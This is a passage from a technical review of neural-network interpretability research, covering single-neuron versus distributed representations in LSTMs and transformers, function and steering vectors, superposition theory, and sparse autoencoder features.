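| The boy greets… | 100% | Small drop at most | Small drop at most |
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | Small drop at most |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | Small drop at most | 54.2% |

A small drop here means less than 10%. Without the right unit, the network was close to guessing when another noun with a different number came between subject and verb. This is because the unit's input gate opens at the subject to store its number, then closes while the forget gate stays near 1, so the number of "car" can't overwrite the number of "boys".

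Another unit, number 1150, appears to control these gates. It has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of the two number units and strong negative ones to their input gates. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, which makes it a good example of a single unit representing abstract structure.

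In simple sentences, removing either number unit made little difference, because other units also represented number. Lakretz and colleagues call this second code distributed, but each of the ten units they identified in it separated singular from plural subjects with an AUC above 0.9, so these look more like imperfect copies than parts of a pattern. They follow only the most recent noun, so they switch to the wrong number as soon as "car" appears. In this network, single units carried the version of number that respects sentence structure, while the version that needs only the most recent noun was spread more widely. This is the opposite of what we would expect if surface features were localised and structure were distributed.

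We shouldn't expect the same from a transformer. An LSTM cell's value is computed partly from its own previous value, *c*ₜ₋₁, but a feed-forward neuron's value at one token doesn't directly affect its value at the next. Designers can add memory to such neurons, as Oskin did in some of his June models. This memory is less important in a transformer, because attention can retrieve information from the subject or the previous newline whenever a prediction depends on it, while an LSTM has to keep everything it will use later in its state.

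These examples differ in more than architecture. Grammatical number in English has two values, which one unit can easily distinguish, while the character count in Haiku has up to 150. A fairer comparison would use the same property in both kinds of network.

### Tasks inferred from examples

A prompt can also set a task that no single token specifies. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a capable model outputs "slow". It has to infer the task from how the words in each pair relate.

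Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector that represents such a task. Their procedure, which they tried on over 40 tasks, works as follows:

1. Give the model many prompts of ten example pairs and a query, keep those it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task.
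3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, and keep the heads that raise the probability most on average over all tasks.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448 heads. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contained only a query word. This raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries the model could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the antonym 55% of the time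 with the vector and 1.5% of the time without it.

The vector doesn't contain the answer, since it is the same for every query. It has much more effect in the early and middle layers than late in the network, so later layers must use it to compute the answer. Some vectors can be combined. Adding the vector for "copy the last item of a list" to the one for "give the capital of the first item", and subtracting "copy the first item", produced the capital of the last item 60% of the time. When given ten examples of that task instead, GPT-J was right 32% of the time. The same arithmetic produced the antonym of the last item only 7% of the time, so not every task can be split up this way.

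A function vector comes from a small share of the heads, but more than one set of heads may work. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads the same way, using 37 tasks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead picks the heads whose output on a task differs most from their average output on general text. On a task labelled "language", only two of the ten heads it picked were among the ten from Todd's method, yet the best vectors from the two sets both scored 0.40. Many heads may therefore carry much the same information about the task.

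*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also reports that function vectors tend to work only when they are taken from key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. Unlike an LSTM cell that holds its content from one token to the next, the transformer seems to assemble this representation of the task where it is about to use it. In the same study, attempts to use function vectors in Gemma 3 models failed.

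### Vectors that steer but do not decode

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) asked whether we can read such vectors as words. He computed them more simply, by subtracting the average residual stream on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them. He tested 12 tasks on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors generally transferred well between differently worded versions of a task. With the antonym vector, the base Llama model answered correctly 74% of the time whether or not the wording matched.

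Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary gave mostly nonsense, even for vectors that produced the right past tense or plural more than 90% of the time. On average, at most 3.5% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were correct answers for the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation, which fits the finding that later layers do most of the computation. But Todd and colleagues got relevant tokens from the projection for some tasks. Their plural vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", and their past-tense vector gave "received" and "changed", though their vector for translating into French gave nonsense.

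The two studies used different models, recipes and layers, any of which could explain why plural vectors decoded to words in one study but not in the other. Whether a vector decodes to words therefore doesn't depend only on the concept. This is a further reason to doubt Oskin's suggestion that his clause-boundary operator failed to decode because the vocabulary has no word for it. Decoding to the right words also isn't enough for a vector to work. When Todd's team built a new antonym vector that matched only the top 100 words of the original, accuracy fell from 48% to 5%.

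Nadaf's title refers to a stronger claim, that steering can work even when the correct answer isn't readable at any layer. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, he checked whether the logit lens placed the correct token in its top ten on prompts without the steering vector. Steering and the lens both succeeded more than 10% of the time in 58 combinations, and only steering did in 10. One of the largest gaps was on capital cities with the base Llama model, where steering reached 88% and the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

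Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The steering test counted an answer if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the logit lens test counted only the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens should give the model's own prediction of the next token. Yet with the steering vector in place, the lens gave the right token for at most 7.8% of capitals at any layer, even though the model was producing them. So the steered model was probably giving many of its answers slightly later, or in a form that the lens test didn't count.

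Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear network to read the answers, and it succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases. Three of the other five involve naming the colour of an object. There are so few common colours that a control network trained on scrambled answers put the right one in its top ten at least 88% of the time. The test could therefore hardly have detected colour information even if it was there. The remaining two cases, first letters in one Llama model and synonyms in one Mistral model, are the best evidence for steering without any readable answer.

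Todd's and Nadaf's vectors don't show how many neurons represent a task, because both come from the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary. A task could be represented as a direction in the stream and still have a dedicated neuron that detects that direction.

### A hundred neurons or a whole layer

Arora and colleagues measured the agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B in neurons, and their results show how concentrated a cross-token computation can be. One of their four sentence patterns is nearly the same as the hard case for the LSTM: "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". The others are simple subjects, subjects followed by a relative clause, and subjects inside a relative clause.

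To rank neurons, they compared each sentence with a version in which the subject's number was different. A neuron's score is

(*a* − *a*′) × ∂*m*/∂*a*

Here *a* and *a*′ are the neuron's activations on the two versions, and *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb. The derivative estimates how much *m* changes with the neuron's activation. To make this estimate more reliable, the researchers treated each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value for that sentence.

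The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives with the other neurons at their averages:

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(no neurons)) / (*m*(all neurons) − *m*(no neurons))

If the preference is 4 in the full model, 1 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.7 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (3.7 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.9. The researchers also set the circuit's neurons to their averages and left the rest of the model intact, which should bring the score close to zero. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the target score on both tests. Circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, a kind of second network that researchers have used instead of neurons, were about the same size.

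These 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The attention heads, which have to carry the subject's number to the verb, kept running. The average activations also preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as that a verb should come next. The circuit therefore contains the neurons that make the difference between "has" and "have", but not all the neurons needed to process the sentence.

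Still, the result rules out a preference spread evenly across a whole layer. A layer of this model has 14,336 neurons, so with an even spread, keeping only 200 of them would preserve about 1.4% of the preference, and removing 200 would hardly matter. In the experiment, keeping only the 200 preserved nearly all of the preference, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it.

The figure of 200 covers all 32 layers and every token in the sentence, which averages about six neurons per layer, and it counts a neuron twice if it matters at two tokens. So it doesn't mean that the subject's number is a pattern over 200 neurons either. Many of the neurons do different jobs. For the "secretaries" sentences, the important neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers, and one in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last token before the verb, the highest-scoring neurons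 are mostly in the last few layers and relate to the form of the coming verb. A chain of steps can involve hundreds of neurons even if each step needs only a few. The 21 units of Oskin's clause-boundary operator, by contrast, were all in one layer and contributed to one direction.

A single neuron can also have a large effect within such a chain. Arora and colleagues gave the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For Dallas, 257 neurons passed the researchers' threshold. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling one neuron from the "say a capital" group up or down could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This neuron influences nearly the same task that Todd's country-capital vector sets. The experiment tested the neuron's effect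 on the answer, but not whether the neuron is active whenever a prompt calls for a capital.

We don't yet know how many neurons the model spreads the subject's grammatical number across. To find out, we would need to train k-sparse probes at each token and layer on sentences like "The secretaries near the car", in which the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. The circuit limits how many neurons matter for the verb, but a single neuron might be enough to reveal the subject's number at any one point in the sentence.

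## Why would a network give one concept a neuron and spread another over many?

The most common explanation is a shortage of neurons. A language model predicts text better if it distinguishes a huge number of words, phrases, names and situations, far more than any layer has neurons. Sharing neurons lets a layer represent more concepts, but the model sometimes confuses them. On this view, a concept gets its own neuron when sharing would cause too much confusion, and its abstractness matters only indirectly.

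### Capacity against interference

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in toy models, networks small enough for a person to inspect every weight. The input is a list of features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. Each feature *i* has an importance *Iᵢ*, which sets how heavily errors on it count. If the network is purely linear, the loss is roughly

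Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(1 − |**Wᵢ**|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *Iⱼ*(**Wᵢ** · **Wⱼ**)²

Here **Wᵢ** is the direction that represents feature *i*. The first term penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes interference between directions that aren't at right angles. In a linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. A ReLU at the output can make it worthwhile for features to share dimensions, because it discards negative interference.

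Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means that the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means that the second is. The network makes errors only when both features are present. It then misses both, because *h* is 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, this gives an average of 2*p*² errors per input. If *h* represented only the first feature, the network would miss the second whenever it occurred, giving an average of *p* errors. For features present 1% of the time, sharing causes 0.0002 errors per input instead of 0.01. For features present half the time, both options cause 0.5 errors per input.

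In the same example, an ordinary probe, which computes a weighted sum, can recover at most half of the variance of either feature from *h*, however rare the features are, but a ReLU recovers rare features almost perfectly. A poor score from an ordinary probe therefore doesn't prove that a concept is missing.

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. They gave the networks five neurons for ten features, each 25% less important than the one before, and varied how often the features occurred:

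| Chance that each feature is present | Features represented | Neurons with a single feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| 20 to 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 |
| 5 to 8% | 8 | 0 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. In the second row, the three most important features kept their own neurons, while the next three shared the remaining two. So common and important features should get their own neurons, and rare ones should share. The exact percentages mean little for language models, because each row describes the best of 1,000 trained networks and the hidden ReLUs in this task only restrict how the network can store information.

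### Twelve neurons and 220 phrases

How often two features occur together matters, as well as how often each occurs. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. Alternating interference arises when only one of two features is present and the network has to distinguish which one. Simultaneous interference arises when both are present and the network has to distinguish this from one feature being unusually strong. A neuron with a threshold handles alternating interference easily, since it only has to separate high values from low ones, but simultaneous interference is much harder.

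Suppose a layer has 12 neurons, and each phrase switches on its own set of three, with each active neuron outputting 1. There are 220 such sets, so the layer can represent 220 phrases. When one phrase is present, the outputs of its three neurons sum to 3. Any other phrase shares at most two of those neurons, so its sum is at most 2, and a threshold of 2.5 identifies the right phrase every time. Each neuron responds to 55 phrases. If the phrases were equally common, someone who took an active neuron as a sign of one particular phrase would be right about 2% of the time.

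Suppose that two phrases can be present at once, and a neuron is on if either phrase uses it. If the phrases use neurons {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, then the phrase that uses {1, 2, 4} also has all three of its neurons on, which is a false alarm. The five active neurons contain ten sets of three. Two of these belong to the real phrases, and the other eight are false alarms.

We could prevent this by never letting two phrases share more than one neuron, but then the layer can represent only 20 phrases. If any number of features can be present together, each feature needs at least one neuron that no other feature uses, because otherwise the others could together activate all of its neurons when it is absent. The layer can then represent at most 12 features, as many as if each had a single neuron to itself. Sharing neurons therefore lets a layer represent more features when they are mutually exclusive,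 but not when they can occur in any combination.

Properties that come in degrees are also hard to represent with shared neurons. Suppose "French" used neurons {1, 2, 3}, and the evidence so far was only strong enough to set each to 0.6. Their sum would be 1.8, less than the 2 that an unrelated feature could produce by setting two of those neurons to 1. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that a phrase such as "social security" is either present or not, while a tally of clues for French can take any value.

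Overlap is sometimes useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia. The networks gave related words similar directions, so "December" partly activated "Christmas". This interference helps on average because the two words tend to appear together. It was most prominent when the networks had to compress heavily or when training penalised large weights. Properties that reliably occur together can therefore benefit from sharing similar directions, although those that overlap unpredictably still interfere with one another.

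### What this predicts for digits, phrases, French and clauses

Fixed phrases have every characteristic that favours sharing neurons. They are numerous, each is rare and sharply defined, and two different ones can't end at the same token. French differs in most of these respects, since it can occur with any topic, helps with prediction at every token of a passage, and comes in degrees. The evidence from Pythia matches the theory's predictions for both kinds of concept. Gurnee and colleagues chose the two kinds with this reasoning in mind, so the theory wasn't just fitted to the results afterwards.

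Still, French text is never German text or Go code, so a French neuron could also detect something else in those contexts with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a neuron that represents one thing in Python code and another in romance novels, with later layers using the context to distinguish them. Exclusivity therefore can't explain why French has a neuron that seems to detect nothing else. The explanation has to be that French is important or comes in degrees.

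On this theory, digits should get a neuron because they are common and useful, and there are few classes of character to represent. Capitals should get one too, because they are also common and overlap with names, headings and the starts of sentences. Capitals score poorly in Oskin's model, which fits the theory only if they matter little to the prediction by that layer. Nobody has measured whether they do.

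Clause boundaries are a more serious problem. They are common, occur in text on any subject, and help predict what comes next, so they should have a neuron. The LSTM unit that tracked whether a verb was still to come fits this prediction well, but Oskin's clause-boundary operator is spread over 21 units.

| Concept | Prediction from interference | Prediction from abstractness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
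| Digits | Own neuron | Own neuron | One unit scores 0.97 in Oskin's model |
| Individual words | Shared, unless neurons are plentiful | Own neuron | Thousands of near-perfect detectors in OPT 66B |
| Fixed phrases | Shared | Own neuron | Shared among a few neurons in Pythia |
| Language of the text | Own neuron | Spread over many | Own neuron in Pythia |
| Clause structure | Own neuron | Spread over many | One unit in an LSTM; 21 units in Oskin's model |

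There is fairly strong evidence that the abstractness rule fails on phrases and on French. The interference argument fails mainly on Oskin's operator, but the evidence for this is weaker because he did not test single units against labelled clause boundaries.

The interference argument is also more flexible, and so harder to refute. "Clause boundary" might be our name for several narrower features, such as "But" at the start of a sentence, a comma before a relative clause, and the end of a quotation. A token is rarely more than one of these, so they could share neurons with little interference, and the argument would then predict what Oskin found. To make a testable prediction, we need to know which features the model distinguishes before we count the neurons.

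### Words are cheap to detect

Two words can't occupy the same position, so individual words could share neurons with as little interference as phrases do. They often don't, perhaps partly because a network can have many more neurons than words. OPT 66B has 2.4 million neurons and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, or nearly 50 neurons per token. But there are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, about 1,000 for every neuron. Although most pairs never occur in real text, the ones that do may still greatly outnumber the neurons.

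Words are also unusually easy to detect, because the embedding already identifies the token. In GPT2-medium's 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√1024, or 0.03. If a neuron's weights point along the embedding of "school", its input is 1 on "school" and about 0.03 on an unrelated word, so even a rough threshold makes the neuron a good detector. Detecting a phrase also depends on attention to bring in the earlier word.

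The same calculation may explain why broad surface categories are harder for one neuron to detect. To detect any of *N* unrelated words, a neuron could use the sum of their embeddings as its weights. Its input is still about 1 on each of these words, but the random overlaps between embeddings add noise of about √*N*/32. The noise is about 0.1 for ten words, but for a thousand it is about 1, as large as the signal. A neuron could therefore detect a short list of digits this way, but not thousands of capitalised words or words that begin with "re", unless their embeddings share a component.

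Real embeddings aren't random, and related words have similar vectors, so this only indicates which categories should be difficult. But it fits the order of Oskin's five surface features, in which newlines came first and capitals last, and the poor results for prefixes and suffixes in Pythia.

But Gurnee and colleagues also cite the embedding to explain why affixes have *no* neurons. If the same fact can explain both why a concept has a neuron and why it doesn't, we can't use it to predict which concepts will have one.

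### Computing many combinations at once

Besides storing features the network already has, a feed-forward layer has to compute new ones, which is a separate reason for spreading features over many neurons.

Consider a layer that receives 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and has to determine, for every pair, whether both are present. A single neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), but there are 499,500 pairs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a much cheaper method:

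1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are present.
2. To check for a particular pair, average the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs.

For example, if 10,000 neurons are each connected to a random tenth of the inputs, about 100 of them are connected to both A and B. When only A and B are present, all 100 have an activation of 1, so their average is 1. When A and C are present but B isn't, only the ten or so that are also connected to C fire, and the average is about 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases. Each further input that is present along with A adds about another 0.1, so the method fails once five or six are present together.

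Each of these neurons is a very poor detector of any particular pair. Its subset contains about 100 inputs, so it responds to nearly 5,000 pairs, but the layer as a whole still computes every pair. The phrase neurons in Pythia also fired on many unrelated phrases each, though usually only one to five neurons stood out for a phrase, compared with 100 for a pair here.

The construction suggests that whether a concept can be detected by adding up clues may matter more than how abstract it is. A single neuron can compute a weighted sum, so it can add up the clues that text is French once attention has gathered them. Detecting clause boundaries seems to require combinations of clues, such as a comma *and* a following subject, or "that" *and* a preceding verb of speech. If each combination needs different neurons, the concept will be spread over many neurons in the layer that computes the combinations.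 A neuron in a later layer could then add the combinations up and detect clause boundaries by itself. We could check this by looking for a concept that needs many neurons in one layer and only one a layer or two later.

Computing with features also takes many more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves lower bounds for networks that must be able to compute any arrangement from a large family of such pairs. The number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but the number of computed outputs can grow only about as fast as the square of the number of neurons. The bound applies to the whole family, so a network with one fixed task could compute more outputs with the same number of neurons.

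Hänni and colleagues also prove that a probe can read every pair from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even though the layer has learned nothing and no later layer uses the pairs. So if a weighted sum of many neurons detects a concept, the model may never have computed that concept for any purpose.

These results assume yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are present at once, and apply to very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that one term in the guarantee is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the proof establishes little about networks of realistic size. Trained networks may also find other solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model of the same task.

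### Sharing when there is room to spare

Concepts sometimes share neurons even when a network has enough to give each concept its own. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network with 16 neurons in its first layer that learned to evaluate eight logical clauses. Training produced overlapping sets of neurons for the clauses, although each clause could have had its own neuron.

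The proposed explanation is that a network has many more ways to share neurons among concepts than to give each concept its own. With 16 neurons, there are about 520 million ways to give each of eight clauses its own neuron. There are about 9 × 10²¹ ways to give each clause a different set of three neurons, and some of these sets must overlap, because eight separate sets would need 24 neurons. Not all of these overlapping arrangements would work, but training that starts from random weights is more likely to end near one of them than near an arrangement with separate neurons.

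Random starting weights can also make one neuron respond to several features, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe work on such a case, in which several features happened to start out aligned with the same neuron and training kept them there. On this account, some polysemantic neurons are accidents, and adding neurons wouldn't necessarily remove them.

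How training measures error also affects the arrangement. Shi and colleagues discuss networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. When training minimised squared errors, the networks handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the errors, each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Fourth powers favour spreading the error across inputs. An error of 1 on half of the inputs gives the same total squared error as an error of about 0.71 on all of them, but with fourth powers the second total is half of the first. Language models train on a different loss, so neither result applies to them directly, but the same inputs and number of neurons can lead to either arrangement.

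### Tests in trained models

Gurnee and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on the weights of the Pythia models. A neuron in a shared code should have large input weights and a large negative bias, so that partial matches don't activate it. The product of the two differed strikingly between roughly the first quarter of the layers, where the phrase neurons are, and the later layers. This supports the theory, but the evidence isn't very specific to shared codes, because a dedicated detector for "school" would also need a threshold high enough to exclude similar words, and the early layers contain many word detectors.

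Another test is how a model's loss changes with its width. If a model packs many features into *m* dimensions in roughly random directions, their squared overlaps average 1/*m*, so the part of the loss due to interference should be proportional to 1/*m*. Shi and colleagues report a 2025 analysis of open language models in which the loss fell as *m* to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. But the analysis treated tokens as the features and examined the layer that produces the final prediction, so it is not direct evidence about feed-forward neurons.

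Researchers have also varied how much a network's concepts need to share neurons. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons reduced interference and improved performance. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports less interference when a toy network routes features to separate parts. Both results suggest that interference is harmful, but they don't show which concepts would get their own neurons.

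The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of neurons and how much from other causes, such as accidents of training.

A controlled experiment could separate the effect of exclusivity from that of abstractness. Researchers could add two invented markers to the training text of a small language model, each of which changes how the following sentences are written. In one version of the text, the markers would never apply to the same passage. In the other, they would apply independently and so often overlap. Their frequency, spelling and effects would be identical in both versions. If the interference argument is right, then across several training runs the markers should share neurons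 more often in models trained on the first version. If abstractness matters instead, they should share neurons equally often in both.

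## Do learned features give a different answer from neurons?

When a concept is spread over many neurons, they may still fire in fixed proportions whenever it is present, which gives the concept its own direction in the layer. Researchers look for these directions by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, which they call features. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a weighted combination of neurons. A concept can therefore be spread over many neurons but represented by a single SAE feature.

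### One entry for many neurons

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version:

**c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**)

**x̂** = *M*ᵀ**c**

Here **x** is the vector of activations, **x̂** is the reconstruction, and **c** lists how strongly each feature is active. Each row of *M* is one feature's direction, with length 1, and **b** is a learned constant for each feature. Training minimises

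|**x** − **x̂**|² + α Σᵢ *cᵢ*

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The second term is smaller when a distributed concept has its own dictionary entry. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and is spread equally over 21 neurons, the number in Oskin's clause-boundary operator. Each neuron's activation is then 1/√21, or about 0.22. A dictionary with one entry per neuron would need 21 active features with a total strength of 4.6, while a single feature along the concept's direction would need a strength of only 1. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the single feature reduces the penalty from 4.6α to α.

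This objective does not depend on what the model does with the activations, so a feature can describe them conveniently without being a step in the model's computation.

### From apostrophes to the Golden Gate Bridge

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. They found features that fired only on apostrophes, full stops, the word "the", or newlines. When they removed an apostrophe feature's contribution, the prediction that fell most was "s", which often follows an apostrophe.

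This feature didn't fire on every apostrophe. One other feature fired in words like "we'll", and another in words like "don't". The dictionary had split apostrophes by context, much as larger models may split capitals among several neurons.

The examples favour surface features because of how the researchers checked them. They counted which tokens activated each feature, which works only if a feature responds to a small set of tokens. They also had GPT-4 describe features and scored each description by how well it predicted the feature's activity. Of the first five features in one layer, the two with the highest scores responded to the number 5 and to words beginning with "w". A feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored below zero. Five features are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect if surface features were easier to describe. Some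 features in the dictionaries did depend on more than the current token, such as one that fired on tokens inside parentheses and predicted the closing parenthesis.

Some features found in a larger model are much more abstract, and a list of words explains them poorly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Others responded both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of such flaws.

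The researchers chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there, which they had to check less directly than surface ones. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, they could calculate how often it fires on Arabic characters. For the bridge feature, they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the text matched the description. The strongest activations matched consistently, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. The ratings measure something like precision, but not how many mentions of the bridge the feature misses.

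The dictionaries were also incomplete. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstruction left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The activations could therefore still represent a concept that has no feature in the dictionary.

### Are the features cleaner than the units they replace?

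SAE features seem to separate concepts better than a model's own units do, but they still mix them. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) listed the 80 most active units in Google's Gemma 2 2B for each of four parts of speech. The four lists had about 38% of their units in common, compared with 18% for lists of features from an SAE with 16,000 features. The researchers also measured how much each unit's activations differed between concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For four news topics, the average was 0.37 for the model's units, 0.65 for the smaller SAE and 0.71 for one with 65,000 features.

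Some of this improvement may come from sparsity alone. The measure gives a unit a perfect score of 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a feature that fires on a single example would get a perfect score whatever it represents. The comparison also uses coordinates of the model's hidden state instead of feed-forward neurons, and we have little reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful.

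Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, using an experiment with people, though they studied an image classifier, ResNet50. For each of 80 neurons, they took the 300 images that activated it most, decomposed the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responded to both dogs and cars, this method might find a direction for just one of them.

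Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. They chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed responses from the 393 who passed attention checks. In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for learned directions; guessing would give 50%.

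Participants could sometimes succeed by noticing that one set showed fish and the other dogs, without working out what the neuron detected. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to match the kinds of object in the two sets, and participants were correct 76.2% of the time for neurons and 85.1% for learned directions. The advantage of learned directions was larger in deeper layers. Removing learned directions also reduced the network's score for the image's class more than removing neurons did, except in the earliest block of layers.

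These results suggest that combinations of neurons can be easier to recognise than single neurons. Colin and colleagues caution, however, that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is. A participant can group images correctly without being able to describe what they share, so a high score doesn't show that people understand the feature.

### Features that respond to one word

The most detailed study of surface features in SAEs is about individual words. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million features from six models. They looked at the 20 tokens that activated each feature most, and counted it as a single-token feature if it met three conditions:

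1. **Gap:** The highest activation exceeds the second highest by at least 30% of the highest. If the highest is 10, the second can be at most 7.
2. **Purity:** The same word, including variants such as "parks" and "Parks", fills at least 60% of the 20 places.
3. **Complete word:** The token begins with a space, which excludes fragments such as "ing".

The first condition may exclude some good detectors. The purity condition implies that the same word can fill several of the 20 places. If those places can hold repeated occurrences of one token, a feature that responded equally strongly to every "Manhattan" would have a gap of zero and fail the first condition.

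The third condition has a much larger effect. In GPT-2 Small, 4,227 features met the first two conditions, but only 364 met all three. Newlines and most punctuation marks don't begin with a space, so the count of 364 leaves out some of the easiest surface features to detect.

Of the 364 features, 331 (91%) were in layer 0. This fits the earlier finding that neurons for single words are mostly in the first layers of GPT2-medium. In Gemma 2 2B, however, Cho and colleagues report that no layer had more than 6% of the single-token features, though they used a different detection method for that count.

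They also report that single-token features become rarer in larger models, falling from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 Small figure divides the total of 364 single-token features by the 24,576 features in just one layer. Dividing by the features in all 12 layers gives 0.12%.

Differences between the dictionaries could explain part of the decline. GPT-2's had 32 features per dimension of the residual stream, while those for the two Gemma models had about 7 and 5. When Cho and colleagues used a GPT-2 dictionary with four features per dimension, the share fell from 1.48% to 0.8%.

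The second detection method selects features whose output direction is unusually close to one token's embedding, without looking at what activates them. By this method, the share of single-word features hardly declines, from about 0.62% in Gemma 2 2B to 0.55% in Gemma 2 9B. But the method covers only the top 1% of features in each layer, so it is a poor measure of how common single-word features are. The evidence that larger models have fewer of them is therefore weak.

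### Removing a word's feature

Cho and colleagues used the second method to choose features for ablation. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's score for the feature's token. As a control, they removed random features of similar strength. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing single-token features lowered the score significantly more than removing random ones in 178 of 208 layers.

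Many of these effects were tiny. The median change in Gemma 2 2B was −0.0024 with one set of SAEs, which reduces the token's odds by about 0.2%. In Llama 3.1 8B it was −0.37, which reduces them by about 31%. The average also varied with the type of token:

| Type of token | Features removed | Average change in score | Share changed by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.52 | 58% |
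| Function words | 1,225 | −0.22 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.07 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.06 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.03 | 9% |

The large effect for digits fits the idea that representing them distinctly is useful to models. But these averages combine models and layers with very different typical effects. If digit features were more common in Llama or in late layers, they would look more important for that reason alone.

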